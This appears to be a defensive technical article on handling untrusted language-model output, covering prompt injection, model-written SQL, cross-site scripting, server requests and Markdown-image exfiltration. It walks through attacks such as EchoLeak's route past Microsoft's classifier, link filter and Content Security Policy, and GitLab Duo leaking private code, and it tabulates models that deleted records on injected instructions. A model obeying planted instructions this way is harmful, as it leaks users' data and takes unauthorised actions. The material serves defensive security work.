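# Isolating untrusted model outputs: how language-model systems store, sanitise and display them

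## Why a model's output counts as untrusted

The text a large language model produces has no effect until something uses it. A browser may display it as part of a page, a database may run it as a query, a second model may take it as input, or a person may act on it. Isolating model output means keeping the text from doing more in each case than the developer intended. Most of the techniques come from web security, where developers have dealt with hostile text for decades, but language models add a new route by which such text can arrive.

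### One request, from question to screen

For example, an employee might ask an office assistant with access to a mailbox and an order database whether a supplier's latest email changes an order's delivery date. Ordinary software called the controller handles everything outside the model, including storing values, calling the model and displaying results. The controller first builds a prompt from the developer's standing instructions, the earlier conversation, the employee's question and perhaps some company documents found by a search. The model responds by requesting a tool that searches the mailbox. The controller runs the search and adds the supplier's email to the prompt. The model then writes a database query to look up the order, and the controller runs the query and adds the result to the prompt.

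The model writes its reply only after that. The controller saves the reply in the conversation history, may also save a note in long-term memory, and sends the reply to the employee's browser, which displays it. A week later, a new question may bring the saved note back into the prompt.

The employee sees one question and one answer, but text from the model also went to a mail search, a database, a store and a browser, and text from an outsider entered the model halfway through. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, describe the same arrangement in web applications generally, where the model sits between the visible page and the services behind it. In their analysis, the security hole is usually already there, in an ordinary component that trusts whatever the model writes, and the model carries an attacker's influence to that component. They compare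 the model in some of these systems to a "confused deputy", the security term for a program that an outsider tricks into using its legitimate rights.

### How an honest user gets an attacker's answer

Prompt injection is text in a model's input that makes the model follow someone else's instructions. The name dates from 2022. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre traces the fault to developers who join their own instructions and untrusted content into a single text, then treat the response as if a firm boundary separated the two. Current models enforce no such boundary. In the office example, the developer's instructions and the supplier's email reach the model as one text, so the model may follow a sentence in the email that is phrased as an order.

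The attacker need not be the user. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) uses "indirect prompt injection" to mean instructions that reach a model through the data or tools it uses while working on a user's query, and adds that such an attack may need no input from the user. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recount an example from a study by Pedro and colleagues, in which an attacker adds a record to a database of job postings. The record has no effect until an honest user asks the site's chatbot which jobs are open. The chatbot's model then reads the record along with the others, and the chatbot tells the user that no jobs are open.

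It is harder to say how often this happens outside demonstrations. Many people have the opportunity, since Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, count site owners, contributors and outside adversaries among those who can plant instructions in a web page. In April 2026 Google reported on a search for planted instructions in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. According to SecurityWeek's summary, after removing false alarms the researchers found harmless pranks, attempts to turn AI agents away, search-engine manipulation, helpful guidance and some malicious attacks. The search looked for known patterns on public pages, so it would miss novel wording, and it did not cover private email.

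There are also few recorded incidents. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance for software developers, ranks prompt injection first among the risks of language-model applications. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it would not make OWASP's top ten if the ranking used only incident counts. OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to prevent it, so fewer clean exploits reach public databases. That may be right, but there would also be few records if the attacks were rare. The case for precaution rests more on the lack of a boundary between instructions and data inside the model than on the number of recorded attacks.

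### Judging output by its origin

Model output is untrusted if the prompt contained text from anyone other than the user or the operator. That text may have shaped what the model wrote, so no program or model should obey the output. A developer can't treat part of the output as trusted, because the model keeps no reliable record of which part of the prompt produced which sentence.

Judging text by its appearance can raise false alarms and miss real injections. Google's scan produced a large number of false alarms, many of them research papers, blog posts and security articles that quote injections to explain them. Respan, a company that sells security testing for AI agents, notes in its summary of OWASP's current guidance that planted input need not be readable by a human or visible on the page. Judging text by its origin has the drawback of catching a great deal of innocent text. Most suppliers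 plant nothing in their emails, for example, but a summary of those emails still counts as untrusted.

Three cases show where the definition is easy to apply and where it strains.

A model's summary of a stranger's email is untrusted, however polite and accurate it looks, because the stranger wrote most of the model's input.

When a user asks for the boiling point of ethanol and the controller adds only the developer's instructions, the model answers from its training alone. No outsider contributed to the prompt, so the output is not untrusted in this sense. It could still be unsafe, though, because strangers wrote much of the training data, and OWASP lists poisoned data as a separate risk.

 

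The trusted label also requires a prompt with no outside text, and a saved memory note or a search result is enough to break that condition. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* is stricter and counts every output as untrusted. It advises developers to treat the model like any other user and check what it sends to other components. The stricter rule makes sense for display and storage because even a correct answer to a question about web design contains web code, which a page should show without running. The narrower definition matters when software has to decide what to allow next, such as whether a model that has just read some text may still send email, because a label shared by every value can't help with that decision.

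The controller can validate a number from a web page by rejecting anything but digits. Digits can't contain a script or a sentence of instructions, so the value is safe to put in a page or a database. But the owner of the web page still chose the number. If it is a price, the user may overpay, and if it is a bank account, the money may go to a thief.

### Where output takes effect

A sink is a place where output takes effect. Two old attacks on web applications explain most of what goes wrong there.

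*SQL injection* is an attack on databases. Applications send commands to a database in a language called SQL, and a careless application builds a command by pasting a visitor's text into it, for example as the name of a customer to look up. If the text contains characters that end the name early, the database treats the rest as part of the command. A stranger can then read or delete records through a form meant for looking up names. When a language model writes the query, the attacker doesn't need to know SQL. In the system that Pedro and colleagues studied, the model turned a plain-English request into a query and the software ran it, with permission to run any statement on any table. Warnings in the prompt against dangerous operations did not reliably prevent them.

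*Cross-site scripting*, or XSS, is an attack on the people who visit a website. A web page mixes text with markup, which can include code that the browser runs. If a site puts a stranger's text into a page unchanged, any code in that text runs in the visitor's browser with the same rights as the site's own code, and it may be able to read the data that keeps the visitor logged in. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a demonstration of this against the chat page of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. The model's reply contained code, which the page ran instead of displaying as text.

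Both attacks work because systems handle data as if it were instructions, as David C says in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*. A database can accept a command and a value separately, and a browser can display markup as plain text, if the application uses these features. A model has no equivalent way to separate instructions from data. This is the main reason to put defences at the sinks, where the two can be firmly separated.

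*Exfiltration* means sending private data to someone who should not have it. It is often the goal of either attack, but can also happen without them. In 2025 Mattermost, which makes workplace chat software, disclosed that its AI plugin failed to restrict which internet domains the model could contact. This let one user extract data, through a prompt injection, from a server that only the victim could reach. Mattermost fixed the flaw in later versions.

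| Sink | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Browser page | The browser runs code from the reply, or fetches an outside image and leaks data in the request |
| Database | A query reads, changes or deletes records that the user has no right to touch |
| Shell or code interpreter | The computer executes the output as a command |
| Page or email template | The template software evaluates the output as code, or the email becomes a vehicle for phishing |
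| File path | The application opens or overwrites a file outside the intended folder |
| Web request from the server | The server contacts an internal address that outsiders can't reach |
| Terminal or code editor | Control codes in the text change what the screen shows |
| Memory or another model | Planted instructions take effect later, in a different task |
| Reader | A person believes or acts on something an attacker wrote |

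The evidence behind these rows is uneven. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian cite documented cases for databases, browser pages, templates and shell commands. For web requests made by the server, they built their own test application and ran five attack scenarios against seven models. The models varied substantially in susceptibility. A better model may therefore lower the odds of a successful attack, but the vulnerability is in the application and remains when the operator changes models.

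### The official definitions

OWASP calls the problem Improper Output Handling. Its 2025 edition defines this as "insufficient validation, sanitization, and handling" of model output before it reaches other components. This definition is broader than untrusted output because it also covers attacks by the application's own users. In one of OWASP's scenarios, a user asks a chatbot for a query that deletes every table, and the application runs it.

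OWASP (2026) published a newer edition of the list on August 3, 2026, which moves Improper Output Handling from fifth to tenth. According to Respan, the entry keeps its core definition but now also covers insecure code that programming assistants generate at scale. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), from a company that sells application security tools, reports that the entry also adds terminals and code editors that interpret control codes, and displays that automatically fetch outside resources. A vote of practitioners determined three quarters of the ranking's weight, and a collection of 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify, determined the rest. Invicti interprets the drop as a sign that other risks became more urgent, and the entry's wider scope is consistent with that interpretation.

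MITRE, an American nonprofit, maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a numbered catalogue of the types of flaw that cause security holes. *CWE-1426*, "Improper Validation of Generative AI Output", describes a product that uses a generative model but does not check, or inadequately checks, whether the model's output fits the intended "security, content, or privacy policy". This is broader than OWASP's entry because it also covers content policy violations that don't endanger a database, such as a chatbot insulting a customer.

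MITRE discourages analysts from using this number to classify real vulnerabilities. The entry may still change, and people misread it: it concerns validation only, while many flaws that involve model output have some older and better-understood cause. MITRE suggests three alternatives:

- CWE-77, command injection, for most cases of prompt injection.
- CWE-94, code injection, where output goes straight into a component that executes code.
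- CWE-116, improper encoding or escaping, where the product should have rewritten special characters so that the next program would take them as plain text.

MITRE kept the wording of CWE-1426 unchanged in its April 2026 *CWE VIEW* of AI-related weaknesses, where it also observes that many public reports of AI vulnerabilities stem from flaws common in all kinds of software. Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) draw a similar connection in *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, matching OWASP's Improper Output Handling to CWE-116 and to CWE-502, the unsafe rebuilding of program objects from untrusted data.

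Some vendors still use the discouraged number. GCVE's *Improper Validation of Generative AI Output*, a page in a public vulnerability database, listed three cases as of July 2026. One is a flaw in Microsoft's Visual Studio Code and GitHub Copilot that let an attacker bypass a security feature. The other two come from Mattermost and support MITRE's concern. One of them is the exfiltration flaw, which came from a missing limit on web addresses. The other let users find out when colleagues had read a channel, which looks like a missing permission check and has little to do with validating a model's output. Incident counts based on this number will miss most of the relevant cases and include a few unrelated ones.

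### Wrong answers are a separate problem

Overreliance means trusting a model's answer without checking whether it is correct. OWASP had an entry under that name in 2023 and has called it Misinformation since 2025. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre distinguishes overreliance from insecure output handling, which concerns what software does with the output before other systems receive it.

Factual errors and unsafe code are separate problems, and a model's output can contain one without the other. A model that names the wrong capital of Australia in plain text misinforms the reader but harms no program. If a model correctly quotes a malicious script, the script may still run when the page fails to escape it. The two problems also need different remedies, because escaping a false statement leaves it false and checking the facts in a reply doesn't stop code in it from running.

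The two problems can overlap in the answer a reader receives. The job-seeker who hears that there are no openings has received a wrong answer planted by an attacker, even though every program in the chain may have handled the text correctly. The problems also overlap in automated systems, where a model's mistake can turn into an action with no attacker involved. Invicti gives the example of a programming assistant that reports a nonexistent security flaw in an urgent ticket, on which an engineer then spends three hours. Tracking the origin of the text would not have caught this mistake, because no outsider had shaped the text.

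## Escaping, validating and sanitising output for other programs

A database or shell can keep data separate from commands only if the application passes the data in the right form. Developers have four main ways of doing this, but writers use the names for them loosely, which can make advice confusing. MITRE's *CWE-116*, the catalogue entry on missing or faulty escaping, lists "output sanitization", "output validation" and "output encoding" as alternative names for the same weakness, although they are different operations.

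*Escaping* rewrites special characters so that the receiving program reads them as plain text. This preserves the content, because the program recovers the original characters. OWASP's *C4* (2018) distinguishes encoding, which replaces a character with an equivalent code, from escaping, which puts a marker such as a backslash before it. Many programmers use either word for both.

*Validation* accepts text only if it fits a stated form, and doesn't change it. *Sanitising* removes the dangerous parts, so the result may differ from what the model wrote. It mainly suits formatted content, such as a web page that should keep its bold type but not its scripts.

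A *parameterised query* sends a database the command and the value separately. The developer writes the command with a placeholder for the value, which the application supplies later. OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* recommends this method and strongly discourages escaping for queries, because escaping rules differ between databases and escaping may not stop every injection.

### One string in three places

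Suppose a model copies the text `O'Brien & Sons, 5 < 7` from a supplier's email, and the application has to show it on a web page, look it up in a database and pass it to a program through a shell, the software that runs typed commands. The apostrophe, ampersand and less-than sign each have a special meaning in at least one of these places, even though nobody wrote the text as an attack.

On a web page, `&` begins the code for a special character and `<` begins a piece of markup. The application should replace them with `&amp;` and `&lt;`, which the browser displays as the original characters. Browsers would probably display this particular string correctly even without the replacement, because a space follows each of the two characters. An application that doesn't escape its output can therefore pass many tests.

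In SQL, apostrophes mark the beginning and end of a text value. If an application pastes `O'Brien` between two apostrophes, the value ends after the `O` and the database parses `Brien` as part of the command. In this example, the result is only an error message. Doubling the apostrophe in the name prevents the error. With a parameterised query, the application can send the string unchanged because the database never parses the value as SQL.

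In a shell, all three characters have special meanings. The apostrophe opens a quotation, `&` ends one command and lets the next one start, and `<` makes the shell read input from a file, here one named `7`. The application can quote the whole string and escape the apostrophe inside it, but it is safer to start the program directly and pass the string as a single argument, so that no shell interprets it. OWASP's *Output Encoding and Injection Prevention* accepts either method.

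| Destination | Characters that need care | Escaped form | Safer alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web page text | `&` and `<` | `O'Brien &amp; Sons, 5 &lt; 7` | None needed |
| SQL query | `'` | `'O''Brien & Sons, 5 < 7'` | Parameterised query |
| Shell command | `'`, `&`, `<` and the spaces | `'O'\''Brien & Sons, 5 < 7'` | Start the program without a shell |

The application can't clean the string once and use the result everywhere. Some web escaping routines also replace the apostrophe, which gives `O&#39;Brien &amp; Sons, 5 &lt; 7`. That version contains three semicolons, and a semicolon separates commands in a shell. MITRE describes a program that escapes a user name for a web page and then reuses the result in a shell command, where the semicolon added by the escaping splits the command in two. If a database stored the web version, a search for O'Brien would find nothing, and a page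 that escaped the stored text again would show `&amp;` in the company's name.

Deleting the awkward characters would avoid most of these problems, but it would also change the text. "OBrien Sons, 5 7" is a different name and no longer compares two numbers. MITRE makes the same point with the surname O'Reilly, which would probably pass validation but still needs escaping before it goes into a query. It is better to store the original text and escape it only on output. OWASP's *Encode and Escape Data* advises escaping text just before it reaches the target system, with a standard, tested routine for each type of destination.

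### Queries that the model writes

Parameterised queries work because a developer fixes the command before any outside text arrives. In the office assistant, however, the model wrote the whole query, so there was no placeholder, and the model's output determined which tables to read as well as which order to look up.

*Prompt-to-SQL Injections in LLM-Integrated Web Applications* (Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues, 2025) found that conventional SQL sanitising tools cannot flag a prompt-to-SQL injection. When the model writes the whole SQL query, the tools have no template with slots to check. The malicious query is also well-formed SQL, even if it lists every user's email address instead of a single job.

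OWASP advises parameterised queries for every database operation that involves model output. Parameterisation would not stop the table-deleting query in OWASP's own list of scenarios, because that query has no inserted value to protect. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey of systems that turn questions into queries, recommends read-only execution and output validation as well, both of which do help.

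Rules in the prompt are a weak substitute for validating the model's output. Pedro and colleagues told the model never to change data and to return only records belonging to the person asking. With GPT-3.5, they got past each rule in all 20 attempts. The models they tested date from 2023, and Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian could not get similar techniques to work on newer ones. But Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian did not try to refine the attacks, so their results are only weak evidence that newer models would resist a determined attacker.

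The simplest remedy is to restrict the database account that runs the queries. OWASP advises granting read access alone where that is enough, and only to the tables the application needs. *SQL Query Engine* (2026) describes a system that switches each database connection to read-only as soon as it opens. The database then rejects any command to insert, change or delete records, whatever the model writes. The developers consider this "strictly more reliable" than prompt rules alone. Read-only access protects the data from changes but does not protect privacy, because a query can still return every customer's address.

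To protect privacy, Pedro and colleagues rewrite the query before it runs. Their software replaces each mention of a sensitive table with a smaller query that selects only the current user's rows, so someone who asks for every email address gets only their own. Rewriting took 1.87 milliseconds on average. A simpler check, which allows only read queries, took 0.7 milliseconds. Attacks on real software provide some evidence that this kind of check works. Two security analysts hired by the team attacked five open-source applications and succeeded in some way against all of them. In one, dataherald, they could manipulate the chatbot's answers but not alter the data, because the application's code refuses any query that writes.

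A fixed set of operations is stricter still. The developer writes a handful, such as finding an order's delivery date, and the model picks one and supplies the order number. Parameterised queries then work again because the model no longer supplies the query's structure. OWASP adds that the database account can have permission to run only these stored operations, with no direct rights to the tables. Users can ask only the questions the developer foresaw. That limit seems worth accepting for a public customer-service chatbot, but an analyst exploring a company's own sales figures would do better with a read-only account and rewritten queries.

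### Templates, commands, XML and server requests

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian apply the same reasoning to other programs on the server. Their documented cases include look-ups of other people's records, as well as the databases, browser pages, templates and shell commands mentioned earlier. They constructed three more scenarios by analogy, covering XML, requests made by the server, and forged browser requests that write to an assistant's memory. These scenarios deserve less weight than the documented cases.

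A template engine builds pages by inserting values into a prepared text, and it can also evaluate expressions in that text. In the case documented by Fengyu Liu and colleagues, an application gave the engine the model's reply as the template itself, so any expression in the reply ran on the server. To prevent this, the developer can keep the template fixed and pass in the reply as a value, much as in a parameterised query.

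Snyk Labs, a security research group, described the command case. It involves a server that lets models manage Amazon cloud services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools. The server assembled commands unsafely, so a tool request could carry a second command. Such servers often run on a developer's machine, where outsiders can't reach them. But an outsider could hide an instruction in a shared code file that leads a coding assistant to make the harmful request for them.

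Some applications let a model write code and then try to filter out the dangerous parts. *TaintP2X* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined a component of ComfyUI, a visual tool for building AI workflows, that checks a model's Python code against a list of forbidden functions before running it. The list didn't cover every way of writing files, and the researchers used one it missed to create a file on the host machine. They recommend allowing only functions on an approved list, or running the code in a sandbox.

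XML is a format for structured documents, and some programs that read it will load other files that a document refers to. In a hypothetical case, a model writes XML for an older business system, an attacker gets the model to include a reference to a local file, and the system discloses the file's contents. Developers can prevent this by turning off the loading of external files in the program that reads the XML.

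For server requests, the evidence is stronger than the label "constructed" suggests. He and colleagues list two earlier public vulnerabilities of this type, one in LangChain, a widely used toolkit for building model applications, and one in the Quivr application.

### The TicketOracle experiment

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tested server requests on TicketOracle, a small web application they built that answers questions about concerts. Its model has one tool, which fetches any web address the model supplies. The tool runs on the same machine as an administrative interface that holds user records and can delete them. The interface accepts requests only from that machine, so it blocks outsiders but accepts requests from the tool.

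In four of the five scenarios, the attacker types a request into the chat to find out whether a service is running at a given port, read the user records, delete a record, or trigger a "silent" request that has an effect but returns no text. In the fifth, the attacker plants an instruction in a concert review, and an honest user later asks about the concert. The researchers ran each scenario ten times on seven models in April 2026. They also tried a stricter prompt that listed the permitted addresses and told the model to refuse all others.

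The stricter prompt stopped every direct attack on every model. The table shows how many attacks out of ten succeeded for each of the remaining combinations.

| Model | Port probe | Reading records | Deletion | Silent request | Planted review, basic prompt | Planted review, stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
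| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The choice of model mattered, but a model that refused in one scenario could comply in another. Gemini refused every port probe but carried out the deletion all ten times. Qwen and DeepSeek obeyed the attacker in the chat almost every time but never followed the instructions in the planted review.

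The exact scores are less reliable than the overall pattern. All ten trials took place in a single conversation, so each reply could depend on the earlier ones, and a score of ten is much weaker evidence than ten successes in separate conversations. Claude's refusals, for example, shrank from long explanations to almost single words. Except for silent requests, a trial counted as a success only if the model both made the request and repeated the result to the user, so the scores may leave out requests that the model made but didn't report.

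Only Llama's result with the planted review appeared to get worse under the stricter prompt. The review falsely claimed that the list of permitted addresses had grown. That claim is more convincing when the prompt contains such a list, which may explain the rise from six to ten, though the rise may also be due to chance.

A bigger limitation is that the list of permitted addresses existed only in the prompt. No code checked an address before fetching it, so the experiment measured how well models follow rules. It did not test the remedy Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend, which is to stop letting the model choose the address. In that design, the model names an event, and the application builds the address from a validated event number and a list of approved destinations. A model misled by the planted review would then have no way to pass on the attacker's address. The application also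 rejects redirects and internal addresses. As a second barrier, network rules can block the server from contacting internal services, and the administrative interface can require a login.

### Whether the model adds a new vulnerability

Work by He and colleagues provides broad support for Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian's claim that the model usually lets an attacker reach an old vulnerability instead of creating a new one. He and colleagues' tool traces whether text from a model can reach any of 236 sensitive functions, such as those that open files or run commands. The same functions cause security problems in ordinary software, and the only difference here is that the text comes from a model.

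Across 4,772 public code repositories, the tool reported 101 such paths in 75 projects. Of these, 74 led to code or commands, 15 to files, 9 to server requests, 2 to email and 1 to a database. The researchers submitted 40 reports, and developers confirmed 7 and fixed 5. The 101 paths are best treated as suspected vulnerabilities, since 36 of the tool's 114 alarms in one evaluation were false. Some false alarms came from code that starts a program without a shell, which the researchers judged not exploitable.

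Research on MCP servers finds long-known flaws. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) looks for unsafe commands, unsafe server requests and file paths that lead outside their intended folder. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) describes models as potentially "a new source of untrusted inputs for existing software sinks". On this account, the model still changes the risk, because it connects outsiders to flaws they could not reach before. In Snyk's case, a stranger could do little with the faulty server until a coding assistant could read the stranger's file.

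Two cases fit the claim less well. The first is a database query written by a model. A conventional web application has no reason to run a complete database command composed from a visitor's words. Developers allow it only because the model needs the freedom to write its own queries, which is a new reason for the old flaw of granting excessive permission.

The second is the job site where a planted record made the chatbot report that there were no openings. When Pedro and colleagues matched their defences against each attack, neither checking nor rewriting the queries helped against this one, because no ordinary program in the chain had a flaw to fix.

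The only defence that worked against this attack was a second model that checks query results for planted instructions. It caught 99.55% of 1,120 malicious prompts and raised no false alarms on 150 harmless results. However, a model had generated part of the test set. Pedro and colleagues also call the method best-effort and expect that targeted attacks could get around it.

The claim therefore holds for what happens at databases, shells and similar sinks, but not for the answer itself. Singh and colleagues find much the same division when they compare OWASP's 2025 list with MITRE's catalogue. They match nine of the ten risks to existing types of software flaw and find no equivalent for misinformation. In *LLM in the Middle*, Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025) also conclude that these systems inherit the threats of ordinary software and add some of their own.

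### What a schema guarantees

Many applications ask the model for structured output, a set of named fields instead of free text. A schema defines which fields the output must contain and what each may hold. For a customer-service chatbot, it might require an order number of three letters and six digits, and an action that is either "track" or "cancel". The controller rejects anything else, so neither field can carry a script or a shell command. Schemas can also limit what reaches a planner from a stranger's text.

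Validation protects a query better when each field accepts only a narrow range of values. OWASP considers it safe to build a query from a value once the application has converted it to a number, a date, a true-or-false value or an item from a fixed list. It doesn't extend this to free text, and warns that validated data isn't necessarily safe to paste into a query. For example, O'Reilly is a valid surname, but its apostrophe can break the query.

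Even a narrow field can hold a value that the user has no right to use. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recount a public report about a chatbot that accepted correctly formatted order numbers and passed them to a look-up function, which never checked whether the user was logged in or owned the order. The numbers were predictable and nothing limited the number of attempts, so the chatbot gave out other customers' email and delivery addresses. Neither a schema nor a parameterised query would have prevented this, because the order numbers were valid. The application needed to search only the current user's orders.

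He and colleagues found a related fault in gpt-engineer, a program that lets a model edit the files of a software project. The model requested each edit through a properly structured function call, and the application added the project folder to the front of the file path. It did so before resolving any parts of the path that meant "go up one folder", so a path could start inside the project and end outside it. The researchers used the fault to create a file outside the project. They recommend resolving the path first, then checking that it lies inside the project folder, and asking a person to approve the change.

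Schema validation also doesn't check whether a value is true. A schema will accept any real calendar date as a delivery date, even one that the supplier invented or the model misread. The application can compare the date with its own record of the order. If they differ, someone may still have to phone the supplier.

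## Displaying formatted replies in a browser

The office assistant's answer still has to reach the employee's screen, usually with some formatting. A reply about a late order might put the new date in bold, list the affected items in a table and link to the supplier's email. Escaping the whole reply would make it safe to display, but the employee would see asterisks and brackets instead of bold type and links. Most chat applications therefore turn the reply into formatted page content, and their developers have to decide which formatting they can safely let an attacker use.

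### From Markdown to HTML

Models usually write formatted text in Markdown, a simple notation that people can read without conversion. Browsers display HTML, the markup language of web pages, so a program called a renderer first converts the Markdown to HTML. The renderer often runs inside the page and inserts the HTML into the conversation.

| Markdown in the reply | HTML from the renderer | What the browser does |
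|---|---|---|
| `**Tuesday**` | `<strong>Tuesday</strong>` | Shows the word in bold |
| `[Order form](form.html)` | `<a href="form.html">Order form</a>` | Shows a link and contacts the server after a click |
| `![Company logo](logo.png)` | `<img src="logo.png" alt="Company logo">` | Contacts the server to fetch the picture |

In Markdown, a link and an image differ by one exclamation mark, but a browser normally fetches an image automatically and follows a link only when the user clicks it.

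Many renderers also pass HTML tags in the Markdown through unchanged, which lets writers use features that Markdown lacks. In a chat application, a model's reply can therefore contain any tag, including tags that run code. Developers commonly place a sanitiser between the renderer and the page. It parses the HTML, keeps the tags on its approved list and drops the rest.

### Running no script and sending nothing out

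A reply that runs no script can still leak data. Suppose the supplier's email contains an instruction that leads the office assistant to end its reply with an image. The image's address points to the supplier's server and ends with a rival's quoted price, which the model added. When the browser fetches the image, it sends the whole address to that server, and the supplier can read the price in the server's log.

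An image request can leak data even if the server returns no picture, and the user may see nothing odd. *Exploiting Markdown Injection in AI agents*, from Checkmarx, a company that sells software security tools, describes a test against Microsoft's Copilot Chat in which no image appeared but the request still sent out a secret key from the developer's machine.

Developers therefore need to guarantee both that the reply runs no script and that displaying it sends nothing to an outsider. Neither guarantee implies the other. Even if the page contacts no outside server, a script could still change what the user sees or act in the user's account on the same site. Sanitisers mostly provide the guarantee about scripts, because their makers designed them to prevent XSS.

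Simon Willison, a software developer who has written dozens of posts about data exfiltration from AI systems, says it becomes possible when a system can read private data, takes in untrusted content, and has some way to send data out. An email assistant needs the private data and can hardly avoid the untrusted content, so Willison considers the third condition generally the easiest to remove. Image loading is one of the most common ways data gets out.

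### DeepSeek: the page ran the reply

The DeepSeek case from the earlier discussion of XSS is the clearest failure of the guarantee about scripts. In late 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger asked DeepSeek's chat page for a list of well-known XSS test strings. According to his account of the test, Embrace The Red's *DeepSeek AI*, the page ran one of them, which used a tag that embeds one page inside another.

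Rehberger then found that such a script could read a session token, the value that proves a user has logged in, because the page kept it in browser storage that scripts can access. Anyone with the token could take over the account. Some sites keep their session tokens in cookies that scripts can't read, which would have limited the damage.

An honest user would have no reason to ask for a script, so an attacker would need to use prompt injection to make the model write one. Rehberger did this by uploading a text file containing instructions that the model followed. In the demonstration, the script only displayed the token on the screen, but it could easily have sent the token to another server too.

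DeepSeek fixed the flaw a day after exchanging messages with Rehberger. N45HT's *Hacking AI with Markdown* describes another flaw in DeepSeek's chat, where the script ran only after the user clicked a link. To fix it, DeepSeek changed its rendering pipeline to sanitise Markdown.

A third report, GCVE's *CVE-2025-26210* (2025), is harder to judge. It describes scripts running on a separate DeepSeek domain, but is marked as disputed because some third parties consider this intended behaviour. Browsers prevent a script on one domain from reading another domain's storage, so a separate domain can be part of a sandbox for code that the user wants to run.

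Rehberger's script ran in the same conversation that produced it. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian point out that an application could save such a reply as a report, ticket or comment and later show it to somebody else. A page therefore needs to sanitise saved replies as carefully as new ones, including those saved before the developer fixed the renderer.

### GitLab Duo: the sanitiser kept the image

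GitLab is a platform where programmers store and review code, and Duo is its AI assistant. *Remote Prompt Injection in GitLab Duo Leads to Source Code Theft*, from the software security company Legit Security, describes how the company's researchers got private code out of Duo without running any script.

Duo reads the whole page the user asks about, including code, comments and descriptions of proposed changes. On a public project, strangers can write much of this. The researchers planted instructions in each of these places, and Duo responded to all of them. Duo also has the user's permissions, so it can read private projects that strangers can't.

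The page passed Duo's replies through DOMPurify, a widely used HTML sanitiser. DOMPurify removes most markup that can run a script, but by default it keeps image, form and link tags. A site that displays users' articles would probably want to keep those tags, but in Duo's replies an image tag was enough to send data out.

In the demonstration, a user asked a normal question about a file in a public project. An instruction hidden in the file led Duo to look up recent code changes in one of the user's private projects and add them, in encoded form, to the address of an image. When the user's browser tried to load the image, it sent the changes to the researchers' server. According to Legit Security, the same method could leak confidential reports of security flaws that GitLab's customers had not yet fixed.

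Legit Security reported the problem on February 12, 2025, and published its account in May, after GitLab's fix. Duo's page no longer renders tags such as images and forms if they point outside GitLab's domain. The rule checks where a tag would send a request, which a sanitiser designed to block scripts is unlikely to check.

The researchers also noticed that the page formatted each reply line by line as it arrived. They suspected that some HTML might take effect before the sanitiser had processed it. Sanitising the finished reply before displaying it would not alone have fixed this flaw, because DOMPurify would still have kept the image tag. Timing mattered more in a Microsoft case a year later.

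### EchoLeak: a link filter and a Content Security Policy

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions from their company's emails, files and chats. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, found that an outsider could extract data from it by sending an employee one email. The employee did not have to open the email or click anything. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) explains how the attack got past a series of defences.

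Microsoft first used a classifier to keep prompt injections from reaching the model. The researchers phrased their instructions as if they were meant for the employee and never mentioned an AI system, and the classifier let the email through. When the employee later asked Copilot a work question, Copilot retrieved the email and followed the instructions.

The next defence was a filter that removed external links and images from Copilot's replies. It recognised the usual Markdown form, where the address directly follows the link's text. But Markdown also lets a writer put the address on a separate line, like a footnote, and the filter missed several versions of this form that the renderer accepted. A filter that searches Markdown for dangerous patterns has to recognise every form the renderer accepts. Checking the HTML after conversion avoids much of this problem, because conversion turns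 every form of image into the same tag.

Microsoft's last defence was a Content Security Policy (CSP), which a website sends to the browser with a page. It lists the addresses the page may load from, with separate entries for images, scripts and other types of content. Before fetching an image, the browser compares its address with the entries for images. If none matches, the browser doesn't send the request, so the data stays on the user's machine. This check applies no matter how the image got into the page or which form of Markdown produced it. A CSP can also stop the browser from running scripts written into the page, so it provides a second barrier if a sanitiser fails.

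The browser therefore refused to load an image from the researchers' server, as Microsoft had intended. However, the CSP governs only the browser's own requests, not what an approved server does after receiving one.

Copilot's policy listed 29 approved image sources, some of which covered every subdomain of a large service. Most belonged to Microsoft products, presumably because Copilot displays images from many of them. The researchers looked for an approved service that would fetch another address on request. They found one in SharePoint, Microsoft's service for company sites and files, but it worked only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. A Microsoft Teams service, which *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes as a preview function, had no such condition. The browser sent the data to Teams, which the policy allowed, and Teams passed it on to the researchers'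 server.

Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025 and published an advisory on June 11. It reported that the flaw had affected no customers. Reddy and Gujral write that Copilot now strips embedded images and footnote-style links from incoming external content, and that Microsoft reportedly introduced options to keep external messages out of Copilot's answers in some contexts. Excluding those messages would remove the attacker's way in, but Copilot could then miss relevant information, such as the contents of a supplier's email.

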